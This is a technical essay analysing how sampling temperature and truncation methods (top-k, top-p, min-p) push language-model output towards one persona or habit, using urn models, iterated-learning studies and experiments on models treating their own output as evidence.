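Min-p at 0.1 removes blue slightly later, when red has more than ten times as many balls. Top-k never removes either of two colours unless k is 1, but it can remove many from a larger set. With k = 5, only the five most common colours at the start can ever come up. A nucleus of 0.9 thins out a large set more gradually. Each colour it drops loses share from then on, until the remaining colours have nearly all the probability. The sampler then drops any of those that have 10% or less, so at most nine colours can last. Truncation alone therefore guarantees the loss of many alternatives when there are many to begin with,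 but it doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

Low temperature and truncation together can eliminate blue very quickly. Suppose that T is 0.5, top-p is 0.9 and the software applies temperature first, as vLLM does. Temperature turns a 75% share for red into a 90% chance, so the sampler drops blue once its share falls to 25%. If the urn starts with three red balls and two blue, three reds in a row are enough to reach that point, and this happens in 48% of runs. If the software applies top-p first, blue stays in the candidate set until its share falls to 10%.

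Whether truncation removes any words also depends on how strongly a persona favours particular words. Suppose personas A and B use "a" 80% and 30% of the time, and "b" otherwise. Top-p at 0.9 never removes either word, because the model never gives "a" a probability above 80% or "b" one above 70%. With top-p at 0.75, the sampler removes "b" once A's weight reaches 0.90. Every word after that is "a", and A's weight climbs towards 1. Under unbiased sampling, B would still have taken over in up to a tenth of the runs that reached this point, so truncation raises A's share of all runs from 60% to between 62% and 67%. B gets no matching advantage, because "b" never reaches the 75% probability needed to exclude "a".

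### Which habits of a text resemble the urn

Writers repeat themselves in roughly this way. A word that is rare across a collection of documents may appear many times within one of them, which linguists call burstiness. Franchini describes a standard model of burstiness that gives each document its own word probabilities and then draws the words independently. Averaged over documents, this is a Pólya urn with one colour for each word. A language model that has learned to predict such documents should raise a word's probability each time the word appears.

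The urn model plausibly describes names, pet phrases, recurring images and themes, because general knowledge of the language does little to predict them and the text so far is the best guide. A story that has already mentioned a village called Elmwick, for example, will probably mention it again. The model doesn't suit words like "the" and "of", whose rates vary little between authors. It also ignores word order, so it can't represent writers' tendency to avoid repeating an adjective within a sentence, or the greater influence that recent words probably have.

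Most habits fall between these extremes, which lowers the threshold temperature. Suppose the predictor bases 30% of its probability on a fixed, even split between "cosy" and "snug" and 70% on the counts. Franchini solves the same equation for two people's wealth, where part of each new unit is a fixed salary and the rest tends to go to whoever is richer. That solution implies that the even split is stable whenever T is above 0.7. At T = 0.8, a lead for "cosy" would shrink over time, while at T = 0.5 it would grow, but only until "cosy" made up about 95% of uses. In general, the threshold equals the fraction of the probability that depends on the counts. If real models work like this, names and phrases should take over at higher temperatures than habits that the language itself keeps in check, though no experiment cited here tests this.

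A text can also move towards one word at T = 1. Franchini describes a variant of the urn model in which some words add more than one ball each time they come up, because writers are more likely to repeat them. The share of the more strongly reinforced word then tends to 1, although the other word never stops appearing. So a drift towards one habit in a long text is not enough to show that the sampler caused it.

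A persona involves many such habits, and they may not settle together. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lipowska and Lipowski, 2018) describes a simulation of a large population of agents, modelled as linked urns, that chose between two words for the same object. An agent chose each word with probability proportional to the square of its past count, and each exchange added to the counts of both speaker and hearer. When every agent could talk to every other, nearly all of them came to use the same word. When agents could talk only to their neighbours on a grid, almost every agent developed a strong preference, but different regions settled on different words and stayed that way. By analogy, the names, tone and themes of a text might each become fixed without forming one consistent persona, if they influence each other only weakly.

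Lipowska and Lipowski concede that a power above 1 is hard to justify for human language. They borrow the idea from economics, where the value of a network may grow with the square of its number of users. The justification is simpler for generated text, because sampling at a temperature below 1 raises the model's probabilities to a power above 1. It is unclear how closely the model's predictions follow the counts. The extreme case is the repetition loop, in which nearly all the probability goes to text that has already appeared.

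### Chains of learners

Researchers who study how languages evolve have analysed a similar kind of feedback, called iterated learning. A learner sees some sentences, infers which language produced them and produces new sentences for the next learner, who does the same. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner uses Bayes' rule and starts from the same prior.

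The answer depends on how learners choose a language after computing the probabilities. If they sample from the posterior, picking each language with the probability Bayes' rule gives it, the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, a language with a prior of 60% has a 60% chance of being the current one, regardless of the first learner's language or the amount of data per generation. This corresponds to unbiased sampling, where a persona takes over as often as its starting weight implies.

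If learners always choose the most probable language, the one favoured by the prior becomes more common. In the paper's example, the prior favours the first of two languages. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous learner has a word for it. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make an error 5% of the time. When the languages agree on the object, the answer doesn't help the learner tell them apart, so the learner follows the prior and chooses the first language. A chain in the second language therefore has a 52.5% chance of switching to the first in each generation. It has only a 2.5% chance of switching back, because that requires an error on an object where the languages differ. In the long run, the first language is in use 95% of the time.

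The size of the favourite's initial lead hardly matters. With these settings, the result is 95% for any prior on the first language between 50% and 95%. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, likewise argue that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong linguistic universals. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes from this that the strength of a learning bias may be unrelated to how widely languages reflect it. Similarly, a persona that dominates nearly every run at a low temperature may have started with only a tiny lead.

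*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which each person learned an artificial language from the previous person's output. The unpredictable variation in the first language gradually vanished, even though each learner had only a weak bias against it. Learners who sample would also end up with regular languages if their prior favoured them, so the results don't show that the participants were choosing the most probable language.

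A test with a language model illustrates the same ambiguity. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used GPT-4, a post-trained model, as every learner in the chain. In one task, the prompt gave the results of ten coin flips and asked how many of the next hundred flips would be heads. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with that rate of heads and put the results into the next prompt. In another task, the prompt gave a man's age and asked how long he would live, and the program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps each and kept the temperature at 1 to match the assumption that learners sample from the posterior.

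Zhu and Griffiths estimate that the chains settled after 1 to 11 steps, depending on the task. The coin estimates started at 30%, 50% and 70% and spread out until most were close to 0% or 100%. This looks like the result of an urn with a power above 1, but the temperature was 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as the model's prior about unknown rates, and they note that it resembles the prior earlier studies found in people.

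Zhu and Griffiths used a different task, judging how strongly a protein affects a gene, to check whether the chains recover a prior that GPT-4 actually uses. They compared GPT-4's separate judgements with the predictions of Bayesian calculations that used different priors. For proteins that activate the gene, predictions using the prior from the chains had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. For proteins that suppress it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the prior from the chains gave a slightly larger average error. These results modestly support the claim that GPT-4 uses the prior recovered by the chains. Zhu and Griffiths never changed the temperature, so the study can't show whether a lower one would exaggerate how strongly the model favours its most likely answer.

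Iterated learning also differs from text generation in what the learner sharpens. Griffiths and Kalish's maximising learner chooses the most likely hypothesis, then produces data at the rates that hypothesis predicts. Given a weight of 0.6 for persona A, this learner would choose A and then write "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20%. A greedy sampler would write only "a", though persona A would rarely do so for long. The two methods are more alike in the coin task, because the answer is a short number and choosing its tokens is nearly the same as choosing the hypothesis.

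Each learner in a chain also starts afresh and learns only from the previous learner's output, so evidence never accumulates and no language takes over for good. In the two-language example, the first language lasts about 40 generations at a time and the second about two. Within a single text, the model conditions on everything that still fits in its context, so a persona that leads early can take over for good. A long story would be more like the chain if a program generated it in instalments and gave the model only the latest instalment each time.

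## When the sampler favours a minority persona, or none

A low temperature doesn't always help the persona with the largest weight. The sampler ranks tokens, and a token's probability depends on both its persona's weight and how varied that persona's wording is. A persona that could open a text in many ways gives each opening only a small share of its weight, so the most likely first word may come from a less likely persona that always opens the same way. The most likely word may also fit every persona equally well, or be evidence against the currently dominant one.

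### A predictable minority

Suppose that persona A has a weight of 0.6 and chooses evenly among ten words, while persona B has a weight of 0.4 and always says an eleventh. Personal letters and form letters differ in roughly this way. Each of A's words has a probability of 6%, and B's word has 40%. The personas share no words, so the first word settles who is writing, and B wins exactly as often as the sampler picks its word:

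| Sampler | Runs that B wins |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | 40% |
| T = 0.8 | 52% |
| T = 0.5 | 82% |
| Greedy | 100% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 63% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 43% |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 40% |

With n words for A, the odds on B at temperature T are

(w(B) / w(A))^(1/T) × n^(1/T − 1)

The first factor shrinks as T falls, because B has less weight than A. The second factor grows, because A divides its weight among n words. In this example, the two effects balance at T = 0.82, and B wins most runs at any lower temperature. Under greedy decoding, B wins with any weight above 1 in 11, because its word is then more likely than any single one of A's words.

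Truncation can produce the same result abruptly. Min-p at 0.1 has no effect in the table because its floor is 4% and A's words have 6% each. If A's probability were spread over twenty words instead of ten, each would have 3%, so min-p would remove them all and every run would settle into B, even at T = 1. Top-p at 0.9 would still give B only 44%, because it keeps adding A's words until the total reaches 90%.

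An early speech model is a possible example. In *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) converted recordings into sequences of sound units and trained a language model on them without any text. The training data was about 6,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers begin their recordings by reading a standard announcement. At T = 1, the model's output, transcribed by a speech recogniser, was varied and loosely grammatical. At T = 0.7, both published samples contained garbled versions of the announcement, such as "only bravos recordings are in the public domain". At T = 0.3, the samples repeated a few words over and over.

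The announcement fits the pattern of a predictable minority, because it takes up a small part of each recording but its wording hardly changes, while the narration could be about anything. However, the model generated these samples from scratch, and an announcement may have been the most likely way for a recording to start. Lakhotia and colleagues published only two samples at each temperature and didn't count how often announcements appeared at T = 1. They described the output at slightly low temperatures as complete sentences from a narrow set of topics, which is consistent with either a majority or a minority taking over.

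### When the likeliest word is neutral

Greedy decoding can also leave the persona weights unchanged. Suppose personas A and B both say "the" 40% of the time. A splits the other 60% evenly among six other words, and B does the same with six different ones. If A has a weight of 0.6, the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, each of A's six words 6%, and each of B's 4%. A greedy sampler picks "the", which both personas were equally likely to say, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The same happens at every later step.

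The resulting text would be bland and perfectly predictable, but it would leave the probabilities of personas A and B unchanged. If the temperature were raised to 1 after a hundred greedy words, 60% of runs would continue as A and 40% as B, the same split as without those words. If the text had instead established A as the persona, nearly every run would continue as A. A reader could not tell these two cases apart from the greedy output alone.

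At T = 0.5, the effect is partial. The sampler picks "the" 84% of the time, so a word that identifies the author appears only about once in six words, compared with three times in five under unbiased sampling. When one appears, it belongs to A 69% of the time instead of 60%. The low temperature delays lock-in but makes the model more likely to settle on A. An experiment that measured only how quickly the model became confident would show the opposite of the expected effect.

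The odds between two personas freeze completely only if both give each chosen word exactly the same probability, which real personas would rarely do. If A said "the" 40% of the time and B 38%, each "the" would multiply the odds on A by about 1.05, and a hundred of them would multiply the odds by about 170. If the difference went the other way, B would take over. Over a long greedy text, a slight difference in how often the personas use the most common words could therefore matter more than their starting weights.

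Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, use "frozen" in a different sense, to describe output that barely varies across runs. They generated ten-token continuations of one prompt with Pythia 70M, a small base model, and found that the output was essentially deterministic below a temperature of about 0.02. This result doesn't show whether the model's predictions had narrowed to one kind of author or still covered several.

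### When a persona's own speech counts against it

Even a persona with nearly all the weight can lose it if the sampler distorts its speech enough. When A's weight is close to 1, the model's predictions are almost exactly A's own habits. Let q(x | A) be A's probability for token x after the sampler has applied the temperature. The average evidence that each token gives for A over a rival B is then

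E(A) = Σ q(x | A) × ln[p(x | A) / p(x | B)]

If E(A) is positive, A's lead tends to grow, so lock-in on A can last. If it is negative, A's sharpened output looks more like B's, and A's lead tends to shrink. Without bias, q equals p, and E(A) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. This is never negative, so unbiased sampling never undermines a persona in this way. For lock-in on A to last against several rivals, E(A) must be positive against each.

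Take a language of three words. A uses them at rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both personas prefer the first word, but B prefers it much more strongly:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first word when A dominates | 40% | 47% | 68% | 100% |
| Evidence for A per word when A dominates | +0.75 | +0.57 | +0.03 | −0.81 |
| Evidence for B per word when B dominates | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.81 | +0.81 |

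The figures are natural logarithms, so +0.75 multiplies the odds on A by about 2.1. Under unbiased sampling, the evidence for A comes from the second and third words, which B rarely uses. As the temperature falls, those words become rarer, and the first word is evidence for B. The net evidence changes sign at about T = 0.19. A run can settle on either persona above that temperature, but every run below it eventually settles on B, even if A started with 99% of the weight. From that starting point, greedy decoding puts B ahead after six words.

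High temperatures can also undermine a persona. Above about T = 1.95, flattening makes B use the second and third words so often that its speech looks more like A's.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. Unbiased samples contain ten errors on average, and fewer than 1 in 30,000 contain none. (The paper gives 10^−100 for this, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) But each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not, so the most probable text has no errors.

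Suppose persona A misspells 10% of words and persona B misspells 1%, with only one possible misspelling for each word. At T = 0.5, the sampler reduces A's error rate from 10% to 1.2%. Text this clean is evidence for B, and the average evidence for A is −0.07 per word. The average favours B below T = 0.69 and A above it. If both personas start out equally likely, a 100-word prompt with ten errors raises the odds on A to nearly 2 million to 1, but at T = 0.5 about 200 words of generated text would typically bring the odds back to even. Top-p at 0.9 would have a similar effect at T = 1, because the correct spelling fills the nucleus by itself, so the sampler always chooses it.

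In this example the text improves as the persona changes, so a user might welcome the change or not notice it. A user who wanted text in the style of a careless writer would have a harder time getting it. The calculation assumes that a real model treats clean generated text as evidence of a careful writer, just as it does clean human text.

A low temperature can't leave every persona unstable, at least if their habits are fixed and every word is possible for each of them. Under greedy decoding, some persona gives its favourite word a probability at least as high as any other persona gives its own favourite. No rival gives that word a higher probability, so repeating it can't make the persona less likely relative to any rival. At any temperature, the convexity of log Σ exp implies that the average evidence summed around any cycle of rivals is never negative, so a finite set of personas can't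 all undermine one another. At low temperatures, the personas that remain stable tend to be those with narrow, repetitive habits.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Applying a low temperature at each token can favour a different persona than applying it once to whole texts. Describing a low temperature as a preference for likely texts confuses the two procedures.

Suppose a text begins with one of two words, at 0.6 and 0.4. The first leads to ten equally likely continuations, and the second to only one. There are therefore ten texts with a probability of 6% and one with 40%, the same eleven probabilities as in the example of the predictable minority. At T = 0.5, sampling token by token gives the first word

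0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%

Sharpening whole texts gives it

10 × 0.06² / (10 × 0.06² + 0.4²) = 18%

The token-by-token sampler would favour the majority persona here if each persona had its own single opening word. It favoured the minority earlier only because the majority's ten options each began with a different word. When those options share an opening word, that word's probability is the sum of theirs. A majority persona with varied texts can therefore avoid losing to a minority persona if its texts all begin alike and diverge later.

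Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling each token at a low temperature is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts, and they call the belief that it is a common misconception. For each possible next token, low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that start with it, then raises the total to a power. Whole-text sharpening raises each continuation's probability to the power first, then adds. Sharpening therefore favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* adds that text sampled at another temperature need not follow any grammar with the same tree structure as the original. By analogy, text sampled at a low temperature may not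 match the habits of any persona in the training data.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) shows the effect of shared openings with a model that chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Each has a probability of 30%, and irrelevant answers have the other 10%. Two of the answers begin with "tap", so it has a probability of 60% as the first token. If the irrelevant answers count as one token, T = 0.5 raises "tap" to 78% and lowers "close" to 20%. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would keep all three equal, at 32% each. Several personas that open in the same way could likewise make a distinctive one less likely to be chosen, even if it is the most likely single persona.

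Token-by-token sharpening can produce texts that are less likely as a whole. In the example with ten continuations, greedy decoding takes the 60% word and ends up with a 6% text, although a 40% text was available. The average negative log-probability of the text, measured at T = 1, is 2.05 under unbiased sampling, 2.23 at T = 0.5 and 2.81 under greedy decoding. Arnold and colleagues found that lowering the temperature also made ten-token texts from Pythia 70M less probable on average over part of the range below T = 0.2. They attribute this to sampling one token at a time. The result comes from one prompt and a very small model, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

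Whole-text sharpening is far more vulnerable to a rare, predictable persona. Yoshida and colleagues consider a perfect model of data in which some examples have been replaced by ten fixed bad texts. If there are 20 good texts, the bad ones must make up more than a third of the data before one of them becomes the most likely output. If there are 2^100 good texts, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, a share of about 8 × 10^−30 is enough. A bad text can therefore be a perfect model's most likely output even if unbiased sampling would almost never produce it.

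A low temperature applied token by token would not find that bad text either. Suppose the good abstracts are built from 100 choices between two equally likely words, and the bad texts, which make up one trillionth of the data, each begin with a different word. At T = 0.5, whole-text sharpening picks a bad text more than 99.99% of the time. The token-by-token sampler has about a 2 × 10^−25 chance of starting one, because it compares the first word of each bad text with two words at 50% each. An ordinary sampler can switch to a rare persona only at a point where that persona's next word is already among the likeliest.

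A real model's most probable response can be empty. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the single most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions. It was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of the model. When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with only one right answer. The most probable response was empty more often for prompts with longer reference answers, although the probability of an empty response did not rise. This supports the idea that an empty response can be the most probable one because the probability of good responses is divided among so many wordings.

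Experiments with approximate whole-text sharpening show mixed results. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to look several tokens ahead when sharpening. Their character-level model produced likelier and more varied text than the original model did at a low token temperature. When they trained GPT-2 to look eight tokens ahead, the medium and large versions achieved a better trade-off between likelihood and repetition. But text can become likelier while becoming less like the range of human writing. On an automatic measure of similarity to human text, GPT-2 Large scored 0.76 under unbiased sampling, 0.57 at a token temperature of 0.8 and 0.41 with their method at 0.9.

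Karan and Du's algorithm requires no retraining. It repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, regenerates everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of the two texts. They report that it nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sometimes beats it on programming, without reducing variety across samples as reinforcement learning does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics and found no clear gain over greedy decoding. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition makes later tokens easy to predict, so a method that favours likely texts may also favour repetitive ones.

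None of these experiments tracked personas, but they suggest where to look for a difference between the two operations. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-text sharpening departs from a base model mainly at a few clustered points where the next token is very uncertain. An opening line that could belong to several kinds of author may be such a point. Comparing the two operations there, with the same model and power, would test whether a minority persona gains from being predictable over a whole text or only from having a likely next word.

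## Whether real models treat their own output as evidence

The calculations so far assume that a model treats its own tokens as if the prompt's author had written them. If real models ignored their own output when inferring who is speaking, a low temperature could narrow the wording of a text but not change its persona. A base model has no obvious way to ignore its own output, because its context doesn't record where each token came from.

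Real models could still depart from the assumption. They may not follow Bayes' rule closely, regardless of who wrote the text. They may also treat their own output differently from other text because of cues such as speaker labels in a chat or the unusual smoothness of low-temperature text.

### Why a model's own words are not evidence

A person's words are evidence about that person because the person chose them, but a sampler's choices, as explained earlier, reveal nothing new about whoever wrote the prompt. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls it a delusion when a model treats those choices as evidence, and traces the mistake to the difference between observing an action and taking one.

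Suppose a model learns from the notes of doctors who always look at a scan before they prescribe. In these notes, 60% of patients have infection A and receive drug A, and the rest have infection B and receive drug B. The model writes a note for a new patient without seeing the scan. If it writes "drug A", it will then diagnose infection A with certainty, because the two always went together in the notes. The patient's chance of having infection A is still 60%.

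At T = 1, the model's notes contain diagnoses in the right proportions, but 48% of them are wrong. With greedy decoding, only 40% are wrong, but the model never diagnoses infection B. At either setting, the model treats every diagnosis as certain once it has written the prescription.

The correct rule is for a model to leave its persona weights unchanged after a token it picked itself, but a model that followed this rule would be bad at writing stories. In the example of personas A and B, its weights would stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however much it wrote, so it would in effect choose between the two authors again at every word. Treating earlier words as evidence gives a story a consistent narrator, and a story has no hidden author for the model to be wrong about. At T = 1, this also produces each narrator in the right proportion of runs. It is harmful when the text refers to something the model's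 words can't change, such as a patient's infection or a user's identity. It also distorts the mix of narrators when the sampler is biased.

Ordinary prediction training doesn't teach a model to treat its own words differently from other people's. Every token in a training text came from the text's author or authors, so the model always predicts better by treating earlier tokens as evidence. The training data never includes a passage written by the model followed by words from an author whom that passage didn't influence. Training on such examples could teach the distinction. In the medical case, a developer could let the model write the prescription and then train it to predict what the real scan showed. The model would also need some way to tell which words were its own.

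### How models update on text from others

Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested the first part of the assumption, that models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), they put a list of coin flips in the prompt and used the model's logits to get its probabilities of heads and tails for the next flip. They supplied all the flips themselves, so sampling temperature played no role.

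Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. The base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Actual flips influenced the predictions more than a stated bias did, and as few as three flips made the predictions much more accurate.

In a further test, the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The predictions fitted Bayes' rule better if older flips counted for less. In the fitted rule, the weight of all earlier evidence is multiplied by a discount factor, g, each time a new flip arrives. The total weight can therefore never grow beyond that of 1/(1 − g) flips, which is a measure of the model's memory. The last column of the table comes from a calculation explained below it:

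| Model | Discount factor | Memory, in flips | Flips for variety to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 | 87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning shortens this memory, but that is true of only two of the three pairs.

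A short memory would matter a great deal if a model generated the flips itself. In the Pólya urn, each new ball matters less as the urn fills up, so at T = 1 the shares settle at some mixture. With a fixed memory, the newest flip never loses its influence. Once the total weight has levelled off, a probability of heads p changes after each flip to

new p = g × p + (1 − g) × (1 for heads, 0 for tails)

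At T = 1, heads comes up with probability p, so the average of the new p equals the old one and there is no drift. But individual runs keep moving until p is close to 0 or 1, where they get stuck. The chance that two draws from the current prediction differ, 2p(1 − p), measures the remaining variety. Each flip multiplies it by 1 − (1 − g)² on average, which gives the last column of the table.

If the fitted rule held for generated text, a model could lose all variety within a run even under unbiased sampling, because it gives older text less weight. A temperature below 1 would speed this up and favour whichever side was ahead. But the rule comes from a coin whose bias changed halfway, where it makes sense to give recent flips more weight. The same models might discount older text more slowly when its author stays the same.

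Forgetting has the opposite effect on personas with fixed habits. If evidence about personas A and B faded at the same rates, an endless series of "a" would raise the odds on A to about 3,700 to 1 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. For the instruction-tuned version, the odds would never exceed 6.3 to 1 (a weight of 86%), so A could never fully lock in.

### Drift on a model's own samples

Falck and colleagues tested models on coin flips that the models themselves generated. Each prompt listed 20, 50 or 100 flips and said that they were independent, with an unknown bias. The model then added half or twice as many flips, in 200 separate runs. If its predictions obeyed the martingale property, early and late flips in these runs would have the same average. To allow for chance, the study compared the differences between early and late averages with those from an ideal Bayesian predictor.

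In the shorter runs, most models stayed within the range expected by chance, though GPT-4 and the smaller of two GPT-3 models often did not. More models fell outside that range in the longer runs. In the longest runs, which added 1,000 flips to an initial 100 and used only Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the share of 1s kept rising.

The paper doesn't state the sampling temperature, so a biased sampler could have caused some of the drift, but probably not all of it. The coins landed on 1 in 30%, 50% or 70% of flips. A low temperature would have pushed results for the 30% coin towards 0, but Falck and colleagues describe a consistent bias towards 1.

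Another of their results is harder to interpret. When GPT-3.5 continued a list of numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. A perfect predictor would produce almost the same variance at T = 0.7, because applying a temperature to a normal distribution multiplies its variance by T. An overconfident model could also do so at T = 1. The two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst in these tests, which fits overconfidence.

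A model that ignored its own flips would show no drift, because its predictions would never change, so the absence of drift would not show that a model learns from them. The spread across runs is more informative. Suppose the prompt lists 50 flips, half of them heads, and the model adds 100 more. Across runs, the share of heads among the new flips has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points if the model ignores its own flips, and 8.5 points if it follows Bayes' rule, because early flips then influence later ones.

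Falck and colleagues measured this spread only in runs half as long as the list in the prompt. At that length, the spread would be 10 points if a model ignored its own flips and 12 if it learned from them. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closest to the Bayesian predictor, but the difference between 10 and 12 is so small that this is only weak evidence that they learned from their own flips.

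The experimenters also had to prevent the models from recognising their own samples. For most models, the flips formed a plain list that didn't show who had produced them. GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface that labels the speakers, so the experimenters moved each generated flip into the user's message before asking for another. The results therefore apply to models that can't distinguish their own output from the data.

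Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked instruction-tuned models for a long list of answers to the same multiple-choice question. Each answer was supposed to be an independent draw from the model's own probabilities, and they instructed Llama-3.1-8B not to condition on its previous answers. A model that did this perfectly would give each option the same probability every time. In an example from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off.

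Adding a few answers in advance greatly reduced the early shift. Kim and colleagues got these "seed" answers by asking the same model the question in the usual way, one answer at a time. The seeds also improved accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's lists gave the right answer for 50% of questions without seeds, 74% with one seed and 78% with five, the same as when the model answered directly. So the model used earlier answers to choose later ones, despite the instruction. Following the seeds improved the result because they came from a prompt that produced better answers.

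Individual runs can lose variety even when the average across runs is stable. If half the runs repeated answer A forever and half repeated B, each answer's average would stay at 50%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They also measured drift from opening sequences chosen from the five most likely, so the histories were probably less varied than unbiased sampling would produce. Their account of the experiments doesn't give a sampling temperature.

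Longer texts showed a similar pattern. When OLMo-3.1-32B wrote a series of worked solutions to mathematics or science problems, the average content of the solutions changed more early in the series than later. Seed solutions again made the average settle sooner.

These studies suggest that a model's predictions can drift even when the sampler isn't the cause, though the unreported temperatures leave some doubt. An experiment on low temperatures therefore needs comparison runs at T = 1. Without them, researchers could attribute drift to the sampler when it would have happened anyway.

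### Earlier replies in a conversation

Chat formats label each message as the user's or the assistant's, so a chatbot could in principle learn to treat its own replies differently. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined how earlier assistant replies affect later ones in real conversations. It uses the term "context pollution" for an error or habit that carries over inappropriately from an earlier reply. In a check of 729 GPT-5.2 responses, a second model flagged context pollution in 14.3% of responses and 39.3% of conversations. In one example from the wider study, a user asked for code using a different method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

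In this test, GPT-5.2 continued the mistakes in the earlier replies as if they were its own, although the replies came from stored conversations with GPT-4 models. When the experimenters replaced the replies with unrelated filler text of the same length, GPT-5.2 apologised in one case for the garbage in its earlier replies. The label on a reply appears to matter more than who wrote it, and the label didn't stop the model from relying on the reply.

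When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies and retested flagged cases, none still showed pollution. They conclude that the content of the replies caused the pollution, not the length of the context. This is plausible, but the test is less decisive than it looks, because an error can't carry over from a reply that no longer contains it. Regenerating the responses with the original replies in place would have been a better control, because it would have shown how many cases disappeared by chance.

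Removing the model's earlier replies also helped on 103 mathematics problems whose details the user revealed over several turns, though accuracy only partly recovered. In some of the failures, a detail the model had invented early on led to a wrong answer. The model treated its own guess as information about the problem, much as the model in the medical example treated its own prescription as information about the patient.

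In this study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and Qwen3-4B also had a top-k of 20. GPT-OSS-20B ran at a temperature of 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95, and GPT-5.2 used the default settings of OpenAI's interface. The results can't show whether a lower temperature makes pollution more common, because no model ran at two temperatures.

In a more striking case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that copies of its Claude model tended to drift towards spiritual themes when left to talk to each other. Self-talk can produce such a drift even at T = 1, so it needn't come from a biased sampler. Each copy reads the other's messages as a user's, but a chatbot writes them, so their words don't follow the probabilities that the model would give to a human user's words. In the drift formula, q therefore differs from p before anyone changes the temperature.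 If the messages are warmer or more reflective than a typical user's, each copy will keep finding evidence that it is in a warm and reflective conversation.

A theme that most conversations reach may have been likely from the start, even if the opening looked neutral. If one model wrote an entire dialogue at T = 1, the share of runs that ended in a theme would equal the probability that the model implicitly gave that ending at the beginning. Showing whether the sampler contributes to the drift would require comparing the same conversations at several temperatures.

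### Recognising low-temperature text

A model that detected signs of a low temperature in its own words could give those words less weight. The hotel review contains such signs. For a reader who knew the model's probabilities, each word sampled at T = 0.5 would add an average of 0.14 to the natural log of the odds that the temperature is 0.5 rather than 1. About 33 such words would raise the odds from even to 100 to 1.

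Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature, which users can set between 0 and 2. At the default of 1.0, it usually denied having a temperature when asked directly. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature and asked whether the setting was high or low. At 0.5, it answered "relatively low", on the grounds that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. At 1.5, it produced ungrammatical text and again denied having a temperature.

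Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model's correct answer about its own sampling temperature can count as a minimal form of introspection. The model has no direct access to the temperature, so it could only infer it from the text in its context. They use the examples to make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often the model is right. A model that always described its temperature as low would also have been correct at 0.5, so that answer alone is weak evidence that Gemini inferred its temperature.

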